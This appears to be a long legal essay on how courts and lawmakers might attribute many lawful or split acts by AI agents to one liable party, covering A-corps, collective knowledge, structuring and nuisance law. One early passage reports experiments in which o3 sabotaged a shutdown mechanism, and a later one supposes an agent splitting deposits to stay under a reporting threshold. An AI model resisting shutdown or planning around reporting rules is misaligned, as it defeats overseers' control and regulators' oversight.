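People are easy to count because each has one body. Arbel and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents are harder to count. An agent can copy itself mid-task, and the copy may inherit the whole conversation so far or only the model's weights. Copies can work alongside models from other companies, and many exist for only a few seconds. A long-running agent may keep its name while its developer updates the weights and its user rewrites its instructions, until little of the original remains. Inspecting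 the weights doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from them.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into units that each pursue a consistent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that caused the harm. They think the law needs both, because a principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to supervise every decision an agent makes. Similarly, if a shop worker attacks a customer, the courts can punish the worker as well as the shop.

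They explain the second problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, only punishing both will work. Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 often sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt described them as the only copy. So at least some models seem to behave differently if other copies will survive.

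For harms made up of lawful acts, thin identity is more useful. An office that allows each person five complaints a year has to know when fifty agents work for the same claimant, but it doesn't need to know the agents' goals.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. The AI that manages it would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A bank would check these credentials against a public register before accepting an instruction. Anything an agent did with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's own act, so a court could add up the acts of many short-lived agents without deciding how many agents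 there were.

Arbel and colleagues expect agents to sort themselves by goal, so nobody else has to work out which agents share goals. They expect this because every agent needs resources, above all computing power, and A-corps would own those resources. Suppose an A-corp's manager is trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another agent, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, offers to help. If the manager gives the other agent full control of the money, that agent may buy the wrong flight, and no court will undo the purchase. So the manager first gives it a small job, such as finding a car to the airport. A-corps whose managers choose badly lose their money, can't pay for computing power and stop operating. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and courts could deter them by threatening their assets.

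This depends on agents having no easy way to get computing power elsewhere. A small model can run on a home computer, and a foreign supplier may not ask for credentials. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. They think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to do so through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do. Banks and large data centres would probably comply, but a supplier that profits from anonymous customers has a strong incentive not to.

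Limited liability is another weakness. An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they put into it. Suppose it holds $1 million and considers a plan with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the expected penalty is only $10,000, because a court can't take more than the A-corp has. Courts could sometimes pursue the owners personally, for example if they had given the A-corp too little capital. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

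In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would open financial, economic and political systems to AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that agents are entering those systems anyway, so they should do so under registered names and with assets that courts can seize. They criticise the bill for omitting the register, the keys and the disclosure of owners, without which a victim may not be able to tell which company to sue.

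However, A-corps would do little about lawful acts that add up to harm. The threat of losing assets can't deter an A-corp from filing a justified complaint, because nobody can sue it for that. A-corps also wouldn't help a welfare office identify its claimants, because it already knows who they are.

The register would help more against a principal who spread claims over many A-corps, since officials could add up the claims by owner. Arbel and colleagues doubt this would happen often, because each A-corp would cost money to register and fund. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has had no reason to, and a legal limit on filings per company would give some firms a reason to create more companies.

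### How courts add up an organisation's acts and knowledge

The law can already treat the work of many people as the conduct of one organisation. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't careless. Businesses probably can't escape liability by blaming their AI agents either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website.

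But vicarious liability only transfers liability for a wrong that somebody has committed. If ten thousand employees each do something lawful, none of them has committed a wrong for which their employer could be liable. A court would instead have to find fault with the company's conduct as a whole, which often depends on what the company knew.

The leading American case on that question is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it knew about this duty and wilfully ignored it.

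The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and another a third, then the bank knew the whole rule. A single teller handled each withdrawal from start to finish, so the jurors didn't have to piece any withdrawal together from several employees' acts. They convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

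The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff, so the instruction on pooled knowledge was "not only proper but necessary". To convict, the jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. There was evidence of both. For example, a former teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

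Other courts have been warier of this "collective knowledge" doctrine. The main criticism comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company (SAIC) advised America's nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material while also working for businesses with an interest in the subject. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly made false claims for payment by hiding these conflicts of interest, and the judgment was about $6.5 million. The trial judge had told the jurors to pool the knowledge of everyone at SAIC.

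The appeals court ordered a new trial. It said that instruction allowed the jury to find fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew about both sets of contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. It quoted another court's complaint about "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who had never been in contact. The court thought it was enough that the fraud statute already covered companies that deliberately or recklessly avoided finding out.

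The criticism of pooling employees' knowledge seems weaker when the employees are instances of one model. People in different departments may never learn what the others know, and asking all of them takes time. A debt collection company with ten thousand instances can log every claim and search the log in seconds. Even a judge who rejected pooled knowledge might call it reckless not to search the log. It isn't settled whether information an instance has processed counts as the company's knowledge, as an employee's knowledge does.

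When one principal runs many instances, courts can usually identify an actor, but there may be no rule against what the instances do in total. For example, judges can restrict people who file meritless claims or abuse court procedures, but someone who files ten thousand valid claims for unpaid debts does neither.

### When several companies' agents work together

It is less clear who the actor is when no single organisation runs the agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that an AI system's independence hides the human choices behind it, and that the system can't bear responsibility because it isn't a legal person.

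Srinivasan describes a case in which company X's agent receives a request and passes part of it to company Y's agent, which calls on an agent from company Z. The harm comes from how the three interact. Vicarious liability depends on a principal who authorised the act, but no human chose this combination of agents. The product liability rules for components are designed for a manufacturer that selects the parts in advance, but here an agent selected them during the task. AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI, but it doesn't specify which of the three should pay. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handover between agents, and legislators to decide how to divide liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

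*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) also relies on records but starts from the relationship between the user and the agent. If the agent works as a simple tool, ordinary product liability law applies. If the user and the agent plan the work together, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional advice. If the agent drifts from its task, courts can treat it like a delivery driver who leaves the route on a private errand, and ask whether the departure was large enough to release the employer from liability. They could use the interaction log to find where the agent went outside what the user had authorised.

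Both approaches should help when something goes wrong during a task, but in the benefit case nothing does. A court reading the log for each complaint would see a claimant asking for help and an agent providing it, with no drift.

### The developer as the single actor

When a million unrelated people use one developer's assistant to write complaints, the developer is the only private party connected to every complaint. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), the more autonomous a system is, the more its maker's liability depends on what the maker could foresee, and the less the user's control matters. A developer can foresee that people will use a general assistant to write complaints.

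A lawsuit in Illinois is testing whether a developer can be held liable for what even a single user files in court. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer said the settlement ruled this out. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and it agreed. She then allegedly used it to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* mentions 21 motions in the first case alone.

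The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI for interference with a contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool and allegedly knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The case was still pending in October 2026.

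If the court accepts the licensing claim, every brief that a chatbot drafted in Illinois, not just those for Dela Torre, could be a violation by its developer, because the licensing rules exempt people who represent themselves but not others who help them. A surge of such briefs would then consist of unlawful acts, and the state could stop it with an ordinary rule about single acts. But many people with good claims and no lawyer would lose the chatbot's help.

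The other claims would be harder to extend to a million users. In the Bank of New England case, the employees' knowledge became the bank's because they all worked for the bank. Each instance of an assistant works for its own user, and the developer isn't the principal. Nippon tries to get around this by pointing to OpenAI's monitoring of chats. If courts accepted that argument, developers might prefer to monitor less.

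Causation is easier to prove against a developer than against a claimant, but still not easy. The benefit office can handle 200,000 long complaints a year and receives a million. If one developer's assistant wrote 60% of them, the office would receive 400,000 without it and still miss its deadlines. Removing the developer's complaints would prevent the failure only if they made up at least 80% of the total and its users didn't switch to a rival.

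Fault depends on what the developer could reasonably have done differently. It could reduce the number of complaints only by turning away people who were entitled to complain, and it seems wrong to call a company careless for not doing that. But if the assistant writes forty pages where four would do, the developer can shorten every complaint by changing the model once, and the claimants lose nothing. A court might find the developer negligent if it didn't make that change after the office had asked for it. Even then, courts rarely award damages to strangers for purely financial losses, which is what most people in the queue would suffer.

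The developer also doesn't always have the best view of the problem. It may see that requests for help with complaints have tripled without knowing how long the queue is at the office that receives them, while the office can't tell which model wrote which complaint. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may not see any of the requests. Developers have the clearest advantage when the harm is spread over thousands of institutions, none of which sees enough of it to notice a pattern.

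If the million claimants use a dozen rival assistants, each developer can truthfully say that the office would have failed even without its assistant. Without deciding whose act the surge was, legislators could require every large developer to keep complaints within a length the office sets, just as they can require every car maker to fit a catalytic converter without deciding which car caused the smog.

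## Legal rules that add up split transactions

If the benefit office limited every complaint to ten pages, an AI assistant could split a forty-page complaint into four ten-page ones. People have long used the same trick with cash and taxes, and lawmakers and judges have responded with rules that treat several lawful acts as one. An official applying such a rule needs a reason to combine those particular acts and no others. Whether the rule can cover AI agents depends mostly on that reason.

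### Cash deposits

The duty to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, which the Bank of New England ignored, also covers deposits. The reports go to the US Treasury and help investigators look for money laundering and tax evasion. A customer could stay under the threshold by making smaller deposits, so two further rules apply. The first, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to add up a day's cash deposits if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person, and to report the total if it exceeds $10,000. The second, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to split a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. This crime, known as structuring, carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

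Suppose a shopkeeper deposits $10,400 in cash in four deposits of $2,600. If she makes them all at one bank on one day and the bank knows they are hers, it must file a report, whatever her reasons. If she makes one deposit a day from Monday to Thursday, no day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank doesn't have to report them. Whether she has committed a crime then depends on why she spread them out. If the shop takes $2,600 a day and she banks each day's takings, she has done nothing wrong. If she had the whole $10,400 on Monday and split it up to avoid the report, she is guilty of structuring, whether she used one bank over four days or four banks on Monday. If four strangers each deposit $2,600 of their own money, neither the reporting requirement nor the ban on structuring applies to them.

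Deposit amounts alone seldom reveal a customer's purpose. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, warns that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday isn't necessarily structuring. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, says that deposits near the threshold don't by themselves require a bank to report a customer as suspicious.

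It can also be hard to tell who counts as one person. In *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they share an owner. A bank can abandon that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one keeps paying another's bills. A debt collector's ten thousand subsidiaries would therefore be presumed independent at first.

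Businesses that receive cash follow a different rule, which adds up payments that belong to the same deal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a car dealer who accepts four cash instalments of $2,600 for one car must add them up, even if they arrive months apart.

### Ratzlaf and the reasons for splitting

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought a $9,500 cheque at each of several banks and used the cheques to pay off $76,000 of the debt. The government never alleged that the cash came from crime.

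The trial judge told the jury that Ratzlaf was guilty if he knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to avoid it, even if he didn't know that splitting transactions was illegal. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. At the time, the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority took this to mean that defendants had to know they were breaking the law.

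The majority read the word so strictly mainly because people split transactions for many reasons. A shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court also recalled its own example from 1873, when cheques of $20 or more carried a two-cent tax. Someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques avoided the tax legally. The dissenting judges answered that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates large cash payments, and so has fair warning.

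Congress sided with the dissent within the year. For offences completed after September 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant acted willfully, only that the purpose was to evade the report, whatever the reason. The shop owner who evades the report because she fears an audit is now a criminal, and the government's lawyers had already accepted that she would be one under their reading of the old law.

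### Tax plans with unnecessary steps

Tax planners can divide a transaction in so many ways that judges have developed broader tests for joining the parts. They trace these tests to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares, and she wanted to sell them and keep the money. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead, on 18 September 1928 she set up a second company. Three days later the first company transferred the shares to the second, and three days after that the second company dissolved and passed them to her. She sold them for $133,333 and claimed the lower tax that applied to a corporate reorganisation.

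Each step fitted the statute's definition. The Court agreed that people may reduce their taxes by any lawful means, and it disregarded her motive. But it held that Congress had meant the statute to cover reorganisations of a business, and that these steps had no business purpose and were "a mere device" for transferring shares to her.

Judges later developed the step-transaction doctrine, which lets them treat a series of steps as one. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's explanation that if a taxpayer going from A to D stops at B and C only to change the tax, the court may ignore the stops. Courts use three tests to decide when the doctrine applies, and the tests can give different answers in the same case.

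Suppose Ann wants to give her son $38,000, but the law lets her give each person only $19,000 a year without reporting it. She gives $19,000 to her son and $19,000 to a friend, who passes it on to the son the next day.

- **End result.** As Justia's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023) summarises this test, the court examines whether separate transactions were really parts of a single one. Ann intended from the start that her son would have $38,000, so the court would treat the two payments as one gift from her.
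- **Mutual interdependence.** Tax Notes describes this as a test of whether one step would have been "fruitless" without the others. Ann had no reason to give her friend $19,000 except to get it to her son, so the court would again join the steps. It might not do so if she had used her son's wife, to whom she could well have given a present anyway.
- **Binding commitment.** The court joins the steps only if, at the time of the first, somebody was legally bound to take the later one. If the friend had merely nodded, this test would leave the two gifts separate. The Tax Adviser notes that courts seldom use it.

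Ann could also give her son $19,000 on 31 December and another $19,000 on 1 January. The Ratzlaf majority mentioned gifts like this as a legitimate way to avoid reporting, because the statute counts by calendar year.

A court can apply the interdependence test without knowing what anyone intended, which makes it look attractive for AI agents, but the test is better at catching needless intermediate steps than at catching a large transaction split into smaller ones. The payment to Ann's friend makes no sense by itself, whereas each of the shopkeeper's $2,600 deposits puts money in her account whether or not she makes the others. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the tax authority wanted to treat the sales of three parcels of land to a conservation charity as one transaction. The court refused because the charity could have bought any one of them without the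 rest. When each part is useful alone, a court has to look at the plan behind them instead.

American courts are still deciding how readily they may judge a plan as a whole. Under a related rule, the economic substance doctrine, a taxpayer loses the tax benefit of a transaction that changes nothing except the tax bill or has no substantial purpose besides reducing it. Liberty Global, a telecoms company, used a four-step plan called "Project Soy" to claim a $2.4 billion deduction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Appeals Court Upholds Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026). The Tenth Circuit (2026) ruled against the company in April, holding that the doctrine can override the literal terms of the tax code. The majority considered the plan as a whole, even if some steps were ordinary business transactions, according to Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic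 Substance Doctrine*. Five months earlier, the Tax Court had been more cautious, holding in another case that a judge must establish that the doctrine is relevant before applying it, as Neumann, Vo and colleagues explain in *U.S. Tax Court Holds That §7701(o) Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*.

Even under the Tenth Circuit's approach, a court needs a plan to judge. One company designed all four steps of Project Soy to work together.

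### Shareholders who act together

Securities law can add together the shares held by several people. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, usually within five business days, so that other investors can see a possible takeover coming. Three funds working together could otherwise avoid disclosure by buying 2% each, so the law treats people who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell a company's shares as one person. The three funds must therefore disclose their combined 6%.

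The funds don't need a written contract to form a group, because a court can infer an agreement from their behavior. But three funds that each buy 2% of the same company without any understanding between them don't have to disclose their holdings. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission explained that shareholders who only exchange views about a company don't become a group. They may become one, even without an explicit agreement, if a large investor tips off others about its coming disclosure so that they will buy first, and they do.

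The same rules can also add together different people's shares when one person or company controls them. Anyone who can vote or sell shares counts as an owner of them, even if the money belongs to someone else. If a company's AI agents managed the savings of a million customers and could trade without asking them, the company might well have to add their holdings together. It probably wouldn't have to if its agents only gave advice and each customer decided whether to take it.

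### Competitors who charge the same price

Competition law depends more on agreement between firms. The owners of two petrol stations on the same road break the law if they agree on a price, but not if each just matches the other's posted price, even though drivers may pay the same in both cases.

The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954). A cinema in a Baltimore suburb had asked the major film distributors for new releases, and all of them had refused. Each had a plausible reason, since a new film would earn more in the city centre. The Court held that parallel behaviour isn't an offence by itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it made such cases harder to bring. Customers had sued the regional telephone companies for staying out of each other's territories. The Court dismissed the case because the complaint contained too few facts to suggest an agreement,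 and each company had good reasons not to expand.

Software has made this rule harder to apply. Rival landlords can license the same program, feed it their rents and vacancies, and follow its recommendations without speaking to each other. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* against Las Vegas hotel guests who had sued over shared pricing software. Each hotel had licensed the software, which didn't pool their confidential data, and remained free to reject its suggestions. The court found no restraint of trade in the licences themselves.

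Lawmakers have since made it easier to treat a shared program as the link. A New York law in force since December 2025 covers software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on its advice counts as having made an unlawful agreement, even if no landlord contacted another. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also eases the burden *Twombly* created, because people who sue under California's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

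The US Justice Department has focused on the data that pricing software uses. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents, agreed to stop basing those recommendations on competing landlords' current private data. It could still train its models on private data at least a year old.

These changes matter for a model with many users because New York can now hold strangers responsible for acting alike through a common tool. But both laws are still narrow. New York's covers only rents and applies only to landlords who were at least reckless, while California's still requires an agreement or coercion. Neither would clearly cover firms whose separately built programs each learn to set profitably high prices.

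### When an AI agent does the splitting

In all these fields, the law joins separate acts because one person performed or controlled them, they served one purpose or deal, or several people agreed on them. Environmental law similarly bars splitting a building project to avoid a review. The shared pricing program comes closest to a new reason to join acts, and New York's lawmakers introduced it by calling the program's use an agreement.

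These links work well against a principal who divides a task among many instances. If the shopkeeper told four instances to each arrange a deposit so that the bank wouldn't report her, she would be in the same position as Ratzlaf. The definition of structuring covers transactions "in any manner", at any number of banks and on any number of days, so using more instances wouldn't help her and might hurt her, because her instructions would be in writing.

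It is less clear what should happen when an agent splits a task unprompted. Suppose the shopkeeper asks the agent to get her $10,400 to the bank with as little paperwork as possible, and it books a courier to take $2,600 on each of four days. She has never heard of the $10,000 threshold, so she didn't mean to evade it. The agent may have planned around the threshold, but it can't be prosecuted because it isn't a legal person.

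A court could attribute the agent's purpose to her, as it might attribute an employee's to a company. Judges would probably resist doing so for a crime that carries five years in prison, and a fine or a duty to file the missing report seems more proportionate. If the threshold appears in the agent's log, prosecutors have unusually direct evidence of why it split the money, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its choice. The only reason in the log might instead be that the courier charges less for small sums. Or the agent might have learned in training that small payments meet fewer delays, without learning that a reporting rule exists. In that case nobody intended to evade the rule, but the Treasury still doesn't receive the report.

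A law-following AI that checked only whether each deposit was below $10,000 would miss the offence, so it would also need to check its own reasons for splitting the deposits. That seems feasible. The phrase "judging one act at a time" slightly oversimplifies what obeying the law involves, because the law already requires an agent to consider several of its principal's acts together when they form a single plan.

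The structuring offence also covers anyone who helps commit it. A developer that advertised an AI assistant for keeping deposits under the threshold could be liable for helping thousands of customers who had never met.

These rules still don't cover the million benefit claimants, who have no common purpose beyond each wanting their own benefit and haven't agreed on anything. More fundamentally, the rules recombine a single sum that someone has divided, such as Ratzlaf's debt or the shopkeeper's cash. Neither the benefit claims nor the surge of complaints started as a single thing that someone then divided.

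### Replacing purpose with effect

Lawmakers could stop requiring a link between the acts and consider only their combined effect. The bank's same-day rule comes close to this. The bank has to know whose money it is, but the rule applies whatever the customer's motives. People tolerate this because the only consequence for the customer is a report.

Even so, banks filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to a letter from Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), which also cites a government audit that found investigators had looked at only 5.4% of them. The threshold hasn't changed in more than fifty years, so inflation has pushed more and more ordinary transactions over it. A bill in Congress would raise it to $30,000 (Office of Rep. Loudermilk, 2026, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*).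 FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury may also act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

A test of effect would do far more damage if it carried the penalties for structuring. The shopkeeper who banks $2,600 of takings every day would become a criminal on the fourth day. Something like this has happened, although the law still formally required a purpose. The American tax authority's investigators used to seize money largely because of a suspicious pattern of deposits, usually without first asking the owner about it. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an inspector general's audit, examined 278 cases in which the source of the money was known and found that it was legal in 91% of them. The owners included restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations.

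Structuring is a crime even when the money was earned legally. But in 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations for their deposits, and in most of those cases the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked the explanations. In 2014 the agency changed its policy to pursue only money from illegal sources, except in unusual circumstances, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

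A test of effect would be even harsher if applied to strangers. If the benefit office can handle 200,000 long complaints a year, lawmakers could forbid any complaint above that number. The claimant who files number 200,001 would then break the law by doing exactly what the previous 200,000 did, with no way of knowing the count. Making all of them liable once the total passes the limit would be no better, because other people's later complaints would turn the early claimants into offenders.

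Both problems shrink if the office publishes the count and the only consequence of exceeding it is a later appointment. Claimants would then know when a delay would apply, and nobody would need to prove why they had filed. The delay could still harm people with urgent claims, so the office would have to see them first.

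## Holding one contributor liable for a harm caused by many

The rules on split transactions apply only where there is a single owner, a plan or an agreement, and a million benefit claimants have none of these. The law of nuisance, which protects people's use of their land and of public places, has no such requirement. English judges have used it since the nineteenth century to hold unconnected people liable for harms that none of them caused alone.

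### Rivers, wheelbarrows and organs

In *Blair v. Deakin* (1887), several factories were polluting the same stream, and people downstream sued one of the owners. The judge rejected the defence that this owner's waste would have been harmless by itself. Every other owner could have used the same defence, which would have left nobody to sue. Lord Justice James had made a similar point in *Thorpe v. Brumfitt* (1873). One wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred can make the path useless, and none of the owners can escape liability by arguing that their own barrow did no damage.

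In *Lambton v. Mellish* (1894), a neighbour sought injunctions against two rival caterers near a common in Surrey, who each entertained day trippers with an organ that played for most of the day. The judge granted both injunctions, reasoning that if two people each know what the other is doing, and their noise adds up to a nuisance, a court can act against either of them.

This rule makes the lawfulness of an act depend on what other people do. A caterer whose organ had bothered nobody could start breaking the law without playing it any louder, because a rival had begun to play nearby. An AI agent trying to obey the rule would need to know what others were doing as well as what it was doing itself.

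The benefit claimants would probably still not be held liable in such a suit. Private nuisance protects the use of land, and judges also consider whether the defendant behaved reasonably. Someone who files a valid claim to meet a deadline is behaving reasonably.

### When removing one contributor changes nothing

For an injunction, a judge only has to decide who must stop, but a claim for damages also requires proof that the defendant caused the harm. The usual "but for" test of causation often fails when there are many contributors.

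Suppose five factories each put 30 kg of waste a day into a river, for a total of 150 kg, and anything over 100 kg kills the fish. If any one factory stopped, the total would still be 120 kg, so no factory caused the deaths by the "but for" test. The NESS test gives the more sensible result that every factory is a cause, just as every claimant was a cause of the benefit office's delays. Any four factories are enough to kill the fish and any three are not, so each factory is a necessary element of a sufficient set of four.

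The test is harder to apply to a small contributor. Suppose the threshold is exactly 100 kg and a sixth factory adds 5 kg. Three large factories and the small one produce only 95 kg, while four large ones exceed the threshold without it. Richard Wright, the legal scholar who named the NESS test in 1985, allowed for this by counting part of a contribution. The small factory's 5 kg and 95 kg of the large factories' waste then form a set that is just sufficient.

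But then anyone who adds anything is a cause, including a child who empties a bucket of paint water into the river. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, addresses this by excluding liability for a trivial contribution to a harm that other people's contributions were enough to produce. A court that followed it would find that each benefit claimant was a cause of the delays but hold none of them liable. Whether such a small contribution is morally wrong is a separate question.

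### Paying by share

If several wrongdoers cause a harm that a court can't divide, the traditional rule is that each is liable for all of it and can try to recover the others' shares from them. The factory that added 5 kg might therefore have to pay for all the dead fish if the other five were bankrupt. Courts have sometimes made each defendant pay only a share.

The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, which later caused cancer in some of the users' daughters. About 200 companies had made it, often to the same formula, and decades later Sindell couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would have to pay her damages in proportion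 to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made those pills.

Over many cases, the *Sindell* rule comes close to making each company pay for the harm it did. Suppose a company sold 20% of the pills and a thousand women each lost $100,000. Under the rule, the company pays each woman $20,000, or $20 million in total. If every woman could have identified the maker, the company would have paid 200 of them in full, which is also $20 million.

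Market-share liability addresses uncertainty about which company caused a harm. In *Sindell*, each woman's mother had probably taken one company's pills, but nobody knew which company's. When factories kill fish together or a million complaints delay an office, there may be no such uncertainty, because everyone contributed to the same harm. For these cases, *Sindell* mainly shows that courts can accept a percentage as a measure of responsibility. Many American courts have declined to adopt even *Sindell*'s approach, especially for products that vary in how dangerous they are.

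Dividing liability into shares also leaves victims without full compensation when some contributors can't pay. In May 2006 Britain's highest court decided that when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and the worker later developed the cancer mesothelioma, each employer should pay only for its share of the exposure. Many of the other employers no longer existed. Within three months Parliament changed the law so that each employer was again liable for the full compensation.

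### The "drop in the ocean" defence

Climate change is the largest test of these ideas. Claimants worldwide filed 249 new climate cases in 2025, bringing the total since 1986 to more than 3,600, according to the Canada Climate Law Initiative's *Global trends in climate change litigation* (2026). Claimants who sue states mostly seek court orders for stronger climate policies, while those who sue companies seek emissions cuts or money.

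In the best-known suit against a state, the environmental foundation Urgenda asked Dutch courts to make the Netherlands cut its emissions faster. The government argued that the country produced only about 0.5% of the world's emissions, so extra cuts would barely affect the climate. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence and upheld an order to bring emissions at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

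The court reasoned that each country is responsible for its own part of the problem, under both the UN climate treaty and the general rule that states mustn't harm each other. Almost any country could call its own share too small to matter, so accepting that excuse from one would mean accepting it from nearly all. The court also held that no cut is negligible, because the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous, and every tonne uses up some of that amount. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because of the pandemic.

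The court in *Blair v. Deakin* had already rejected the excuse that "everyone could say this." The argument that every tonne counts is newer, and whether it holds depends on how each contribution affects the harm. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide makes warming slightly worse, but an additional complaint to an office with plenty of spare staff may delay nobody.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, concluded in a July 2025 advisory opinion that all states must take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so commits an international wrong. The wrong is the failure to take care, not the emissions themselves. The court thought it scientifically possible to work out each state's contribution, and said an injured state can hold any other state responsible for that state's own breach. To get compensation, the injured state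 must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses.

The court's advisory opinion isn't binding, but it is relevant to lawful acts that add up to harm. The court included a state's failure to regulate private companies among the possible breaches. A company whose emissions broke no domestic rule might owe nothing, but the state could be liable for setting no rule, which places responsibility on the party that can control total emissions.

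### What the Shell appeal kept and struck out

A company can't regulate its competitors, and this limit decided much of the Dutch case against Shell. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030. The order included "scope 3" emissions, which for an oil company come mostly from customers burning its products and make up by far the largest part of the total.

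In November 2024 the appeal court in The Hague upheld the principle behind the order, that Shell owes a duty of care to limit its emissions. It held that the human right to protection from dangerous climate change helps to define that duty, and that obeying existing climate regulations doesn't necessarily fulfil it. But the court struck out the 45% target. Shell was already on course to make large cuts in the emissions from its own operations, and the judges found no scientific agreement on what percentage a single company must cut from its customers' emissions.

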